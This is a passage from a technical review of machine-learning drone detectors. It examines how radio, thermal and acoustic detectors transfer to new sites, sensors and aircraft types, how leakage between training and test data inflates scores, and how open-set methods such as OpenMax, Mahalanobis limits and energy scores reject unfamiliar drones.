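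Theory does not predict the decisive quantities, which are how far a new aircraft's embeddings will be from the library's, how much two sites will diverge, and how often a detector will classify a new type as background. Researchers can measure all three, but a result for one receiver or network may not hold for another. They also have to check what about a withheld drone was new to the sensor. If the drone shares its radio system with one in the training data, a high detection rate may show only that the receiver recognised that system.

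## Tests that train on one set of recordings and evaluate on another

Researchers can directly measure how far two sites diverge by training a detector on recordings from one and testing it on recordings from the other. They then compare the result with the detector's home score, its score on unseen recordings from its own training domain. The meaning of the gap depends on what else changed along with the site, so the most useful comparisons are those where little else changed.

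### From a shielded enclosure to the open air

Rostami and colleagues recorded CageDroneRF indoors and outdoors. Indoors, they put the receiver and its antenna inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks outside radio signals. The drone sat just outside the cage, very close to the antenna, with its controller in the next room. They picked channels with little other traffic and tuned the receiver to the middle of the drone's signal. Outdoors, they kept the same sampling rate but raised the receiver's gain from 50 to 76 decibels, and the drones flew at various distances and heights amid other transmissions. The outdoor spectrograms are visibly noisier and more cluttered.

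They then trained a classifier that labels each signal at three levels, an approach called *hierarchical classification*. From coarsest to finest, the levels are the modulation (the way the radio wave carries data), the communication protocol and the drone model. A single network reduces the spectrogram to one embedding, which three output layers, one for each level, take as input. Training minimises a weighted sum of the three layers' errors, so the embedding has to work for all three tasks. The table gives the accuracy on outdoor recordings.

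| Level | Classes | Trained indoors only | Trained indoors and outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modulation | 3 | 69.95% | 89.42% |
| Protocol | 5 | 66.11% | 87.34% |
| Drone model | 27 | 42.07% | 69.63% |

The coarse levels score higher partly because they are easier. A network that confuses two models with the same protocol can still be right about the protocol and the modulation. If the classes were equally common, a random guess would be right one time in three for modulation and one time in 27 for model. Noise probably also makes models harder to tell apart than protocols. A protocol fixes broad features such as bandwidth and burst length, which remain visible through considerable noise, while two models that share a protocol may differ only in details that noise hides. Rostami and colleagues call the model level the most sensitive to a change of surroundings, but they didn't test why.

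The coarse levels also transfer better when measured by the drop in accuracy, but not by the relative increase in errors. Leaving out the outdoor recordings lowered accuracy by 19 percentage points at the modulation level and 28 at the model level. But modulation errors nearly tripled, from 10.6% of signals to 30.1%, while model errors about doubled, from 30.4% to 57.9%. An operator who trusts the coarse label because it is usually right would notice the increase.

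The benefit of outdoor data is also hard to measure exactly. Rostami and colleagues held the amount of indoor data constant and added the outdoor data, so the mixed training set was larger as well as more varied. They also don't say whether the outdoor training and test spectrograms came from separate recordings. If they didn't, the classifier may have recognised some recordings rather than the drones in them. A simpler classifier for 20 drone types in the same library reached only 53.49% in an ordinary test, so the 42% was not a drop from near-perfect performance. Many of the simpler classifier's errors were in types that had few training examples.

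The indoor-outdoor test shows how much accuracy a detector can lose on aircraft that are already in its library. Rostami and colleagues separately tested aircraft types missing from the library, using a method that flagged about 74% of unknown samples as new.

### Two thermal cameras on the same flights

The Hamburg2 library allows an even more controlled comparison because two thermal cameras, one made by FLIR and the other by InfraTec, filmed the same drone flights at the same time. In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026) trained one detector on each camera's footage of a harbour and tested both on footage of a university campus. They scored the detectors by mean average precision, requiring a predicted box to have an overlap of only a quarter with the true box instead of the usual half.

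On FLIR footage, the detector trained on InfraTec images scored 0.614, almost as high as the 0.625 of the detector trained on FLIR images. On InfraTec footage, the FLIR-trained detector scored only 0.459, compared with 0.690 for the InfraTec-trained one. New aircraft cannot explain that loss, because both cameras filmed the same ones. A single "distance" between the two cameras, such as the divergence in Ben-David and colleagues' bound, could not predict it either, because that distance is the same in both directions, while the loss was much larger in one.

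The cameras differ in resolution, optics, and how they process heat readings into images. Most thermal cameras apply automatic gain control, which adjusts each frame's contrast to the scene. In one FLIR sequence, the contrast jumped, apparently because of this adjustment, and the detector lost a drone that was still visible in the following frames. So a camera's software can change the image of a familiar aircraft enough that a detector misses it. The comparison between the cameras is imperfect, however, because they had different viewpoints and fields of view, and the InfraTec test set has 2,446 frames while the FLIR set has 14,251.

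### Every thermal library against every other

Lenhard and colleagues extended the comparison to two more thermal libraries. CST Anti-UAV has about 238,000 frames, filmed from rotating platforms and from drones in flight. LRDDv3 has about 30,000, all showing one drone filmed from another. They trained the same detector from scratch on each set and tested each trained version on all the sets. The detector was YOLOv8l, from a widely used family of networks that find and box objects in a single pass over the image. In the table, each row is a training set and each column is a test set, scored by the same lenient rule.

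| Trained on | CST | Hamburg2 | FLIR half | InfraTec half | LRDDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CST | 0.747 | 0.732 | 0.751 | 0.543 | 0.010 |
| Hamburg2 | 0.291 | 0.685 | 0.692 | 0.619 | 0.002 |
| FLIR half | 0.277 | 0.609 | 0.625 | 0.459 | 0.001 |
| InfraTec half | 0.131 | 0.622 | 0.614 | 0.690 | 0.095 |
| LRDDv3 | 0.426 | 0.746 | 0.764 | 0.619 | 0.418 |

Detectors trained on other datasets almost completely failed on LRDDv3. The one trained on CST missed 99.9% of the drones in LRDDv3, and nearly all of the few boxes it drew were wrong. Yet the detector trained on LRDDv3 transferred to other datasets better than any other detector did. Transfer may be so much worse in one direction because LRDDv3 shows heat in colour while the other datasets show it in grey, but Lenhard and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of colour from the effects of viewing angle and scenery.

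On Hamburg2's test footage, the detectors trained on LRDDv3 and CST scored 0.746 and 0.732, while the one trained on Hamburg2 itself scored 0.685. The gap was larger on the FLIR half. The amount of data doesn't explain LRDDv3's better result, since it has 18,460 training frames and Hamburg2 has 49,741. A likelier explanation is that LRDDv3's footage is more varied, covering cities, countryside, forest and open fields, while Hamburg2's training footage shows one harbour. The test footage shows a campus that appears in none of the training sets, so the Hamburg2 detector's only advantage was having trained on footage from the same cameras.

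The thermal images in *LRDDv3* (Peterson, Mayers and colleagues, 2026), the library that transferred best, all show the same type of aircraft, a DJI Mini 3. Most drones in these sets cover so few pixels that their type is barely visible, so backgrounds may matter more than the variety of aircraft. That would not hold for a radio receiver, because a different drone model may transmit a completely different signal.

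When Lenhard and colleagues scored the boxes more strictly, Hamburg2's own detector again scored highest, at 0.495, against 0.416 for the CST detector and 0.358 for the LRDDv3 one. Differences in labelling may explain much of that reversal. CST's boxes fit tightly around the drone's body, Hamburg2's include the arms and the blurred propellers, and LRDDv3's are looser. Suppose a detector trained on tight labels finds a drone and draws a box of 10 by 5 pixels around its body, but the test label is a box of 14 by 7 pixels around the whole aircraft. The smaller box lies entirely inside the larger one but covers only 51% of it. The detection passes a threshold of one quarter, barely passes at one half and fails at anything stricter.

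### Training data, model size and missed drones

The choice of training data affected scores more than the choice of model. Lenhard and colleagues trained seven YOLO detectors on CST, ranging in size from 3.2 million parameters to 43.7 million (YOLOv8l), and they scored between 0.648 and 0.759 on CST's test set. One newer model nearly matched YOLOv8l, scoring 0.742 with about a fifth as many parameters. When the model stayed the same and only the training library changed, scores on that test set ranged from 0.131 to 0.747.

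The range across models might have been wider with a more varied selection, since all seven belong to two generations of one family, while the libraries differ in camera, scenery and labels. All seven also started from random values, so the results don't show how a model pretrained on other images would do. Still, if a site's detector works poorly outside its training recordings, the result is a good reason to collect more varied recordings before buying a larger network.

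The detectors missed many drones even when tested on the same dataset they were trained on. At the confidence threshold in the study, the lowest miss rate on CST was 41.9%, and more than a third of that detector's boxes were false. YOLOv8l missed 53.7% of drones, but only 3% of its boxes were false. It missed 70.5% of drones that covered fewer than 64 pixels, compared with 34.3% of those that covered between 256 and 1,024.

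These rates are per frame. A camera that records 25 frames a second gives a detector many chances to spot the same aircraft, so a detector that misses drones in half the frames doesn't necessarily miss half the drones. But the misses cluster where a drone is about as warm as its background, and a drone can stay in front of such a background for some time, so the detector can miss it in many frames in a row.

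Ordinary cameras show a similar gap between home and foreign scores. Peterson and colleagues trained four copies of a YOLO detector on different photo libraries and tested them all on Det-Fly, a set of 13,300 photographs of drones taken from the air. The detectors scored between 0.330 and 0.485, this time at the usual threshold of one half. The paper also cites a score of 0.966 for another model on Det-Fly. Peterson and colleagues' detectors took in images at 640 by 640 pixels, although Det-Fly's originals are in 4K. On LRDDv3's own test photographs, enlarging the input to 1,920 by 1,920 pixels raised the score from 0.543 to 0.822, so input size alone, rather than foreign training data, could account for much of the gap on Det-Fly.

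The four training sets also differ in how many types of aircraft they show. Training on DUT Anti-UAV, which includes 35 drone models, gave a score of 0.431, while training on LRDDv3, which has one type of target, gave 0.485. LRDDv3 is about ten times larger, so this comparison can't separate the effect of variety from that of size, but here too, including many aircraft types did not guarantee good transfer. Computer-generated images add another difference between training and test data, and *SimD3* (2026) reports that transfer from them to two unseen sets of real photographs "remains challenging".

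### Pretraining and altered recordings

Better training can recover some of the performance a detector loses on recordings from a different set. Reuter and colleagues tried two remedies on their acoustic detector. One was *pretraining*, or training a network on a broad task before the narrow one. They first trained the network to recognise general sounds from AudioSet, a large collection of sound events labelled by people. They then replaced its last layer with a single output for "drone" and trained it further on drone and background recordings. This second stage took 15 passes through the data, compared with 120 for a network that started from random values. A pretrained network already has features that distinguish many kinds of sound, so it probably depends less on quirks of the few recording sessions that contain drones.

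The other remedy was *augmentation*, or randomly altering training clips to expose the network to conditions missing from the recordings. Reuter and colleagues added four kinds of alteration one after another. The table shows how many drone clips the detector flagged in five outside collections, with the threshold set to give 1% false alarms on the team's own background recordings.

| Training | What the added step does | Drone clips flagged |
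|---|---|---|
| From scratch | | 70.1% |
| Pretrained | Starts from general sounds | 78.3% |
| With microphone filters | Imitates the frequency response of other microphones | 81.6% |
| With background noise | Mixes in other sounds, 10 to 20 decibels weaker than the drone | 81.8% |
| With frequency masking | Blanks out up to three frequency bands | 81.8% |
| With pitch shifting | Raises or lowers the drone's sound by up to five semitones | 82.5% |

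Shifting the pitch by five semitones raises every frequency by a third or lowers it by a quarter, much as if the rotors were turning at a different speed. Of all the alterations, this comes closest to imitating an unfamiliar aircraft, yet it added only 0.7 points. Each figure is an average over ten training runs that differed from one another by 1.0 to 1.5 points, so the last three steps produced no clear gain. The table also doesn't show what pitch shifting would achieve alone, because each step was added to the earlier ones.

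Pretraining also raised the detection rate in new sessions with the team's own microphones, from 86.0% to 92.0%. Adding the four alterations raised it only to 92.1%. A developer who tested only with those microphones would have seen no reason to include the microphone filters, although they added 3.3 points on outside recordings.

The results varied widely between collections. In two of the five foreign collections, every version of the detector flagged more than 98% of the drone clips, even the version trained from scratch. In Audacity, the hardest collection, the rate rose from 16.6% to 66.2%. Because each collection counts for a fifth of the average, Audacity accounted for about 10 of the 12.4 points gained overall, and the other four collections improved by about three points on average. Audacity includes material from the web, and Reuter and colleagues suspect that audio compression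 left traces in it that their alterations do not imitate.

The five foreign collections contained only drone clips, so the team measured false alarms on other recordings. The detector flagged about 1% of roadside traffic clips, in line with the planned rate. On a collection of everyday sounds, it flagged 1.9% to 2.5% of clips, with the highest rate from the version with all the alterations. At one decision a second, 2.5% means 90 false alarms an hour instead of the planned 36.

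No foreign collection tested for both missed drones and false alarms, so the scores above 98% are hard to interpret. If an unfamiliar microphone raised the detector's score for everything it recorded, the detection rate would be high, but the detector would also flag recordings without drones. Testing background clips from the same microphones would show whether this happened. Reuter and colleagues also acknowledge that some drone models may appear in both the training and the foreign recordings, so the gain is mainly evidence about new microphones and places.

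### Models trained on general images

Vision-language models are pretrained on huge numbers of images paired with text, and they answer in words rather than choosing from a fixed list of classes. *DroneGround* (Pandat, Rajasekhar and colleagues, 2026) adapts one of these models, PaliGemma, to describe what a drone is carrying. A YOLO detector finds the drone and crops the picture around it, PaliGemma writes a short description, and a keyword search picks out the type of payload. Pandat and colleagues kept PaliGemma's original weights frozen and trained a small set of added ones on computer-generated pictures.

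On payload types missing from this training, the system reached an F1 score of 80.4%, against 42.7% for a conventional closed-set detector. Broad pretraining evidently helped it handle objects absent from the drone pictures. But bags and boxes are common in ordinary photographs, so PaliGemma's pretraining data very likely included them. That data may have included nothing similar to a custom-built airframe.

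The result also provides little evidence about finding drones, because an ordinary detector still does that. If the detector misses an aircraft, the vision-language model never receives an image of it. To learn whether general-purpose models can reduce such misses, researchers would have to test them on whole scenes, with and without unfamiliar drones, and count both misses and false alarms.

### Leakage between training and test data

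Splitting clips at random can also create a gap between home and foreign scores by inflating the home score. If 80% of the clips go to training, a test clip from the middle of a recording has a 96% chance of having at least one of its two neighbours in the training set. A detector can then score well by recognising the recording rather than the drone, but it loses this advantage on new recordings. This is a form of *data leakage*, the accidental use of test information in training. Researchers avoid it by putting all the clips from a recording in either the training set or the test set.

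*How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?* measures the effect on DroneRF, the early radio library with three drones. The receivers captured the lower and upper halves of the band separately, and pairing the halves leaves ten independent recordings: four each of the Parrot AR and the Parrot Bebop, one of the DJI Phantom and one without a drone. Only the AR and the Bebop have enough recordings for a proper test. When clips were split at random, a classifier told these two apart with an F1 score of 0.74, averaged over the two types. When the test held out one whole recording at a time, the score fell to 0.46, about what guessing would achieve.

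A separate breakdown in the same study gives 0.52 rather than 0.46 for whole recordings, which shows how little eight recordings can settle. In that breakdown, almost all of the inflation comes from clips of the same file landing on both sides of the split. The classifier was a random forest, a collection of decision trees, working on a few hand-chosen measurements. The study shows that a random split of DroneRF can produce a respectable score for a classifier that has learned nothing it can use on a new recording. It doesn't prove that the neural networks with near-perfect reported results on DroneRF would also fall to guessing, because the random forest scored far lower than they did, only 0.74 even with leakage.

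The score for detecting whether a drone was present barely changed. But the library had only one drone-free recording, so clips of the same background had to appear in both training and testing. The test therefore can't show how much this overlap contributed to the score.

The mechanism is easier to see in a simulation from the same study, where each recording had its own disturbance unrelated to the type of drone. The best achievable accuracy on a new recording was about 65%. As the disturbance grew, accuracy under a random split rose from 63% to 100%, while accuracy on held-out recordings fell from 62% to 49%. Using 32 recordings of each type instead of eight only partly fixed the problem, as the random split still gave 97%.

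The measured effect is much smaller for sound. *EchoHawk* examines a public collection whose 1,332 drone files come from 257 sessions. It compares a split that keeps clips from the same file together with one that also keeps whole sessions together. At a 5% false-alarm rate, keeping sessions together lowered a random forest's detection rate from 93.7% to 87.5%, so its misses roughly doubled. A neural network's rate fell from 97.9% to 96.8%, a difference well within the study's margin of error.

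These recordings may simply be easy to classify. They form one of the two foreign collections on which every version of Reuter and colleagues' detector exceeded 98%, and the drone-free clips in *EchoHawk*'s test are everyday noises and speech rather than vehicles or machinery that hum like a drone. Leakage inflates scores most when the real task is hard, because recognising the recording then offers the biggest advantage. It is therefore a bigger problem for telling two similar drones apart by radio than for telling a nearby drone from speech.

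Newer libraries have the same problem. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the samples for a given drone and flying condition in DRFF-R2 generally come from one continuous recording. They nevertheless report 96.04% accuracy at distinguishing 26 flying conditions from one-millisecond clips, after dividing the data into training, validation and test portions. Each saved stretch of signal lasts about 1.4 seconds, enough for some 1,400 such clips. The 26 conditions include hovering at 10, 30 and 50 metres as separate classes, and a network might tell these apart by other differences between the recordings. DRFF-R2 does contain recordings of the same drones on different days, so a cleaner test could train a network on one day's recordings and evaluate it on another's.

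Changing the hardware between training and testing is a stronger safeguard still. *Compact convolutional neural networks for AI-based drone detection system* (2026) describes a radio detector developed with chunks of signal split 80/10/10 between training, validation and testing. Its developers then ran live trials with a different product from the video transmitter that had supplied the training data. Both products came from the same manufacturer, so the trials were only a small step towards unfamiliar hardware, but the detector could not benefit from having trained on other chunks of the same recordings.

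### How much of a loss comes from the aircraft

Even with clean splits, a test from one library to another usually changes the aircraft, the sensor, the place, the distance and the labelling all at once. Suppose engineers could measure the detection rate in all four combinations of known or unfamiliar aircraft and home or new conditions, and got these invented figures:

| | Known aircraft | Unfamiliar aircraft |
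|---|---|---|
| Home sensor and site | 95% | 85% |
| New sensor and site | 80% | 60% |

A typical test across libraries compares only the 95% with the 60%, so it can't separate the causes of the 35-point loss. The new conditions alone account for 15 points and the new aircraft alone for 10. The remaining 10 appear only when both change, perhaps because the detector can handle a strange rotor sound or street noise but not both together.

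CageDroneRF's indoor-outdoor test and the paired thermal camera test measure how new conditions affect accuracy on known aircraft. Accuracy fell sharply in both, so a poor score on a different set of recordings is not by itself evidence that a detector has trouble with unfamiliar aircraft. The two tests don't rule out such trouble either, because neither included an unfamiliar type of drone.

Distance can distort the comparison as much as a new sensor can. Reuter and colleagues' detection rate fell steeply with distance even though the microphones and drone models stayed the same. If one library's pilots flew farther from the microphone than another's, the detector would appear to transfer badly between the two libraries.

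To isolate the aircraft's effect on detection, engineers need to record several types with one sensor, at one site and over the same distances, and leave one type out of training. Any extra misses on that type are then much more likely to come from the aircraft itself.

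## Experiments that withhold some drone types from training

Researchers can test how a model handles unfamiliar drones by withholding some types from training. A team with recordings of 24 types, for example, might train a model on 18 and test it on samples from all 24. The model should name the 18 known types and label the other six "unknown". In these experiments, the same receiver has usually recorded every type.

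Most experiments that withhold drone types from training use radio signals, and they measure how often the model rejects a withheld type by labeling it as unknown. The usual scores don't distinguish between a withheld drone mistaken for a known type, which would still raise an alarm, and one mistaken for background. A model that rejects 74% of samples from withheld types may therefore still detect some or all of the other 26%.

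### Two error rates and their trade-off

The two main figures are the share of samples of known types that the model classifies correctly when it can also reject them, and the share of samples of withheld types that it rejects. They have to be read together, since a model that rejected everything would score 100% on the second. Moving the rejection threshold improves one figure and worsens the other.

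Some studies also report a summary score, the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), that doesn't depend on a single threshold. It is the chance that the model gives a random unknown sample a higher unfamiliarity score than a random known one, so guessing would give 50%. Suppose two known samples have scores of 1 and 3, and two unknown samples have scores of 2 and 4. The unknown sample scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 75%.

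The AUROC does not measure whether the model names the known samples correctly, but the *open-set classification rate* (OSCR) does. The OSCR is the area under a curve that plots the share of known samples the model both accepts and names correctly against the share of unknown samples it wrongly accepts. In the example, the OSCR is also 75% if the model names both known samples correctly, but it falls to 50% if the model misnames the one with a score of 3.

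Scores also depend on how much of the test is new, which Scheirer and colleagues' openness formula measures. With six types withheld, openness is about 7% if the detector was trained on eighteen types and 24% if it was trained on four.

### A threshold on confidence

The simplest rule rejects a sample when the classifier's top probability is low. Gu, Soltani and colleagues (2021), in *It's a Bird, It's a Plane, It's "That" UAV*, tested a version of this rule on seven commercial drones. They recorded the drones in an anechoic chamber, a room that absorbs radio reflections, then trained a network on six drone models and withheld the seventh.

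Their network classified each transmission in many short slices. For each known model, they derived a limit, such as the mean minus one standard deviation, from the top probabilities of correctly classified training slices. They derived another limit from the share of slices in each transmission that the network classified correctly. They then compared each test transmission with the limits for the model it most resembled.

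The rule accepted 93% of known drones as known but flagged only 15% of new ones. Rejecting 7% of all transmissions at random would have flagged 7% of the new ones, so the rule did little better than chance. Gu and colleagues tried several ways of setting the limits, testing each on the same withheld drone, a Skydio 2, and the best result was 29%. They attribute the failure to known and new drones producing similar values. The network's confidence scores were about as high for aircraft missing from its training data as for those in it, which is the overconfidence that the softmax allows.

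### Fitting the extreme distances

OpenMax, which Bendale and Boult proposed in 2016, checks whether a sample is unusually far from the class the network predicted. Gao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe its steps and build on them in *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition*.

For each known type, the software takes the training samples that the network classified correctly and averages their class scores from before the softmax. It measures how far each sample's scores lie from that average and keeps only the largest distances, because the boundary of a class depends on its extremes. It then fits a Weibull distribution, a standard curve for extreme values, to this tail:

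$$F(d)=1-\exp\left[-\left(\frac{d-\tau}{\lambda}\right)^{\kappa}\right].$$

Here *τ* is the distance at which the tail starts, *d* is a distance greater than *τ*, *λ* sets the tail's width, and *κ* sets its shape. *F*(*d*) is close to 0 for an ordinary member of the class and close to 1 for a sample farther out than nearly all members. The larger *F*(*d*) is, the more OpenMax reduces the class's score, and it adds the amount removed to the score of an extra "unknown" class.

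In the earlier example, a classifier gave an unfamiliar drone scores of 4, 1 and 0. With *τ* = 2, *λ* = 1 and *κ* = 2, a distance of 3.27 gives an *F* of 0.80. If OpenMax adjusts only the top class, its score drops from 4 to 0.8 and the unknown class gets 3.2. After the softmax, "unknown" has a probability of about 80%, whereas the ordinary classifier assigned 94% to the wrong drone. The full method also adjusts the next few classes, by smaller amounts.

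OpenMax has no fixed confidence threshold, but engineers still have to choose the tail size, which is the number of extreme distances used in the fit. The tail size affects how readily the method rejects samples. MetaMax, a later variant, fits Weibull curves to the class scores without calculating class averages or distances from them.

### The three-sigma rule

Liu and colleagues measure distance in the embedding instead. For each known type *k*, they calculate the average embedding *μ*ₖ and the covariance matrix *Σ*ₖ, which records how widely the type's embeddings spread in each direction. The *Mahalanobis distance* of a new embedding *z* from that type is

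$$d_k(z)=\sqrt{(z-\mu_k)^{\top}\Sigma_k^{-1}(z-\mu_k)}.$$

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a sample is from a drone type's average, relative to that type's spread. A point 2 units from the average has a Mahalanobis distance of 1 if the standard deviation in that direction is 2, but 4 if it is 0.5. The model finds the nearest type and accepts the sample if its distance is below that type's limit, which is the mean distance of the type's own samples plus three standard deviations.

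If a type's recordings have a mean distance of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the three-sigma limit is 3.5, and the model accepts an unknown drone at 3.1 as that type. A two-sigma limit of 3.0 would reject the drone. But if the distances follow a normal distribution, it would also reject 2.3% of the type's own recordings, compared with 0.13% at 3.5. Liu and colleagues describe the three-sigma limit as a 99.7% boundary, but that figure excludes both tails of the distribution, and their rule rejects only unusually large distances.

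Distances can't be exactly normal, because they can't be negative. If the embeddings follow a bell curve in every direction, their distances follow a chi distribution, which has a longer tail on the far side. The three-sigma limit would then reject 0.56% of the type's recordings in two dimensions, and the rate approaches 0.13% with hundreds of dimensions. Neither error rate matters much. Cantelli's inequality guarantees that no more than 10% of distances lie beyond the three-sigma limit, whatever their distribution.

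A drone with several flight modes is a more serious problem. Suppose 80% of a type's recordings lie about 1.5 from its average, and the other 20%, from a different mode, lie about 4.0 away. The mean distance is still 2.0, but the standard deviation is now 1.0 and the limit rises to 5.0. The model would accept an unknown drone at 4.8, even though none of the type's own recordings lie that far out. This is plausible because one drone's signals in Liu and colleagues' data formed separate groups, which the researchers linked to its operating modes.

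The normality assumption applies only to the known drones, so even if it held exactly, it could be used to predict how many known samples the rule rejects but not how many unknown ones it accepts. Liu and colleagues tested the rule on a single split of 18 known and six withheld types. They report that it successfully rejected the unknown drones and show the outcomes in a matrix, but they give no rejection rate. They acknowledge that the normal approximation needs more testing in complex radio environments.

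A *one-class* method can draw a boundary without assuming that the data follow a bell curve. *Physics-Informed Generative Augmentation for Open-Set UAV Classification* (2026), a radar study, defines the task as learning a boundary around one known class to separate its members from everything else. It uses a one-class support vector machine, which can fit an irregular boundary around the embeddings of all the known drones together. The developer sets roughly what share of training samples may fall outside. Such a boundary could enclose samples from two flight modes without enclosing all the space between them, but a separate classifier is still needed to identify which known drone a sample inside it comes from.

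Engineers can also use the same technique for anomaly detection by training it on drone-free recordings, so that it flags any signal unlike the usual background. This requires no drone library, but a new Wi-Fi router nearby may also trigger it.

### Contrastive training

Distance rules work best when each known type forms a tight cluster with empty space around it. *Contrastive training* encourages this by comparing samples with one another. In the supervised version that Gao and colleagues use, the loss for a sample *i* is

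$$L_i=-\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_p/T)}{\sum_{a\neq i}\exp(z_i\cdot z_a/T)}.$$

*P*(*i*) is the set of other samples of the same type in the training batch, and the sum in the denominator runs over every other sample in the batch. The product *z*ᵢ · *z*ₚ is large when two embeddings point the same way, and the temperature *T* controls how strongly the loss responds to differences. Training lowers the loss by aligning embeddings of the same type and separating those of different types. Training includes no unknown drones, so embeddings of a withheld type can still fall inside a known type's cluster.

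In *BISSIAM*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) used an earlier version that needs no type labels. They converted each radio signal into a picture, rotated the picture to make altered copies, and trained the network to give copies of the same picture similar embeddings. To test for unfamiliar drones, they treated background recordings and the two Parrot drones from DroneRF as known classes and the DJI Phantom as the new one.

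Li and colleagues first set each class's limit at its largest internal distance, and the system recognised 50% of new-drone samples as new. A few outlying samples had stretched the Parrot Bebop's limit to 0.837. Lowering it to 0.306, which still covered about 75% of that class's internal distances, raised the rate to 90%. Li and colleagues warn that this limit may not generalise. They had examined how test accuracy changed with the limit, so their choice wasn't independent of the test. DroneRF's only Phantom recording was also made with the drone connected but not flying, so the network may have responded to that session or mode rather than to the drone model.

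### Energy scores

An energy score combines a sample's distances from all the known classes into one number. *Open-Set UAV Signal Identification Using Learnable Embeddings and Energy-Based Inference* (2026) introduces a method called GE-OSR, which learns one reference point *c*ₖ for each of *K* known classes. The distance *D* between an embedding and a reference point is one minus the cosine of the angle between them, and the energy is

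$$E(z)=-\frac{1}{T}\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp\left(-T\,D(z,c_k)\right).$$

The energy is in effect a smoothed version of the distance to the nearest reference point. With *T* = 10, a sample at distances of 0.1, 0.9 and 1.0 from three reference points has an energy of about 0.10, while one at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 has an energy of about 0.56. Unlike the softmax, this score rises when a sample is far from every class.

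Training pulls the energies of known samples towards a low target value. The threshold is the mean of these energies plus a chosen multiple of their standard deviation, calculated as a running average during training. This resembles the three-sigma rule, but a single threshold applies to all classes. At that threshold, GE-OSR classified 94.00% of known samples correctly and rejected 98.83% of unknown ones. It wrongly rejected known samples unevenly across classes, including about 22% of those from one class.

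However, the ten classes in this experiment were ten individual aircraft of the same model, the DJI Phantom 4 RTK. The network was trained on four of them and had to reject the other six using small differences between their transmitters. This is useful for recognising individual aircraft, but it doesn't test an unfamiliar type. A detector meant to recognise models should accept all ten, because they are all Phantom 4 RTKs.

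In *TASE-Net*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2025) address a different problem, the shortage of recordings of each known type. Their network includes a Gaussian mixture model, which describes data as several overlapping bell-shaped clusters and so could suit drones with more than one mode. They report that it greatly outperformed other deep-learning methods in Monte Carlo simulations, which repeat a test many times with random variation. This repetition can show how noise affects a method's performance, but it doesn't add new kinds of aircraft to the test.

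### Gao and colleagues' test on 25 classes

Gao and colleagues used DroneRFa, a library of 24 drones and flight controllers plus a background class. They treated 19 of the drone classes and the background as known and withheld the other five from training. They extended OpenMax by training a generator to produce artificial samples of the known classes. They labelled the artificial samples that their classifier got wrong as "unknown", then retrained only the final layer on these and the real data.

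They also ran two earlier methods on the same split: S3R, the source of Liu and colleagues' distance measure, and UIOS, which was designed for retinal images.

| Method | Known samples named correctly | Withheld samples rejected |
|---|---|---|
| S3R | 90.86% | 99.20% |
| UIOS | 95.12% | 93.92% |
| Ordinary OpenMax on Gao and colleagues' network | 95.23% | 93.84% |
| Gao and colleagues' full method | 95.12% | 96.08% |

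S3R accepted only 0.8% of withheld samples as known, compared with 3.9% for Gao and colleagues' full method, and some sites might accept more false rejections to get that lower rate. Gao and colleagues favour their own method partly because its two rates are nearly equal, but a site has no particular reason to want equal rates. Almost all of S3R's errors on known samples were rejections. It rejected about a quarter of the samples from each of three known drones, the DJI Matrice 100, Matrice 200 and Inspire 2.

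Even the full method would produce many false "unknown" labels in use. In the test, about 84% of the samples it labelled "unknown" came from withheld drone types, but those types made up roughly a fifth of all test samples. The published rates imply that it also labelled about 4.8% of known samples "unknown". At that rate, if only one sample in a hundred came from an unfamiliar drone, about 17% of its "unknown" labels would be correct.

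The method also recognised only 90.1% of background slices and labelled the rest as a drone or unknown. A site that treated both labels as alarms and made one decision a second would get about 357 false alarms an hour. The real rate might be lower, because preprocessing removes weak stretches of signal and may have left mostly the busier background. Still, a plain ResNet, a standard image network, recognised 97.5% of background slices with the same rejection rule. Without rejection, the full network's overall accuracy on known classes was 99.4%, so most of its errors on known classes come from the rejection step.

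### The effect of the input signal

Preprocessing had a larger effect on Gao and colleagues' results than their changes to OpenMax did. Their software divided the signal into short pieces, discarded those below a strength threshold, and joined the rest into 3-millisecond slices. Without this step, the otherwise complete method rejected only 65.04% of withheld samples, 31 percentage points fewer than with it, while its accuracy on known samples was almost unchanged.

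Drone radios transmit in bursts, so a slice of raw signal may contain only background. If a slice from a withheld drone is empty, the network may reasonably label it as background, but the test counts that as a failure. Four of the five withheld classes were remote-control systems, whose signals may leave more gaps than the continuous video links of many DJI drones. Some of the improvement may therefore come from removing slices that contained no drone signal. At long range, the same strength threshold could also discard the drone's signal.

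Neither contrastive training nor a transformer improved the ResNet on its own. The plain ResNet rejected 91.28% of withheld samples. Adding contrastive training lowered this to 90.48%, and adding a transformer instead, a network that relates distant parts of the spectrogram to one another, lowered it to 87.60%. Combining all three raised the rate to 96.08%, but the combined model has nearly 300 times as many parameters as the ResNet alone.

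A rejection rule can also fail when engineers use it without the training it was designed for. When Gao and colleagues applied the UIOS rule to their own network, it rejected none of the withheld samples, although the complete UIOS method had rejected 93.92%. A rule's performance on one network is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform on another.

GE-OSR's results also depended heavily on how the network represented the signal. The basic version had an AUROC of 70.09%. Adding a component that uses the signal's overall frequency content to adjust the features extracted over time raised it by 16.29 points. The reference points added another 4.84 points, and the energy training added between five and six.

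### MetaMax on CageDroneRF

Rostami and colleagues got much lower scores on 14 drone types from CageDroneRF. They treated ten types (1,915 spectrograms) as known and withheld the other four (265 spectrograms) from training. They trained on 60% of the known spectrograms, validated on 20%, and tested on the remaining 20% and all the spectrograms of the withheld types.

MetaMax rejected 196 of the 265 unknown samples, or 73.96%, and correctly identified 75.98% of known samples. The margin of error on the rejection rate is probably larger than the five or so percentage points that independent samples would give, because samples of one type resemble one another and only four types were withheld. Those types averaged 66 samples each, so almost all of the 69 failures could have come from a single type that MetaMax nearly always accepted. They could also have been spread across all four types. The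 overall rate doesn't show which happened, and the two cases would mean very different things for an operator.

Not all errors on known types come from rejection. Rostami and colleagues' 20-type classifier had no option to reject, and its accuracy was 53.49%. MetaMax's higher score on known types therefore reflects an easier selection of drones, not a benefit from rejection. If a network confuses known types that often, the embeddings of those types probably overlap, which leaves less empty space where an unfamiliar drone could stand out. A rejection test on all 20 types might have produced worse results.

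### Why rejection rates range from 15% to 99%

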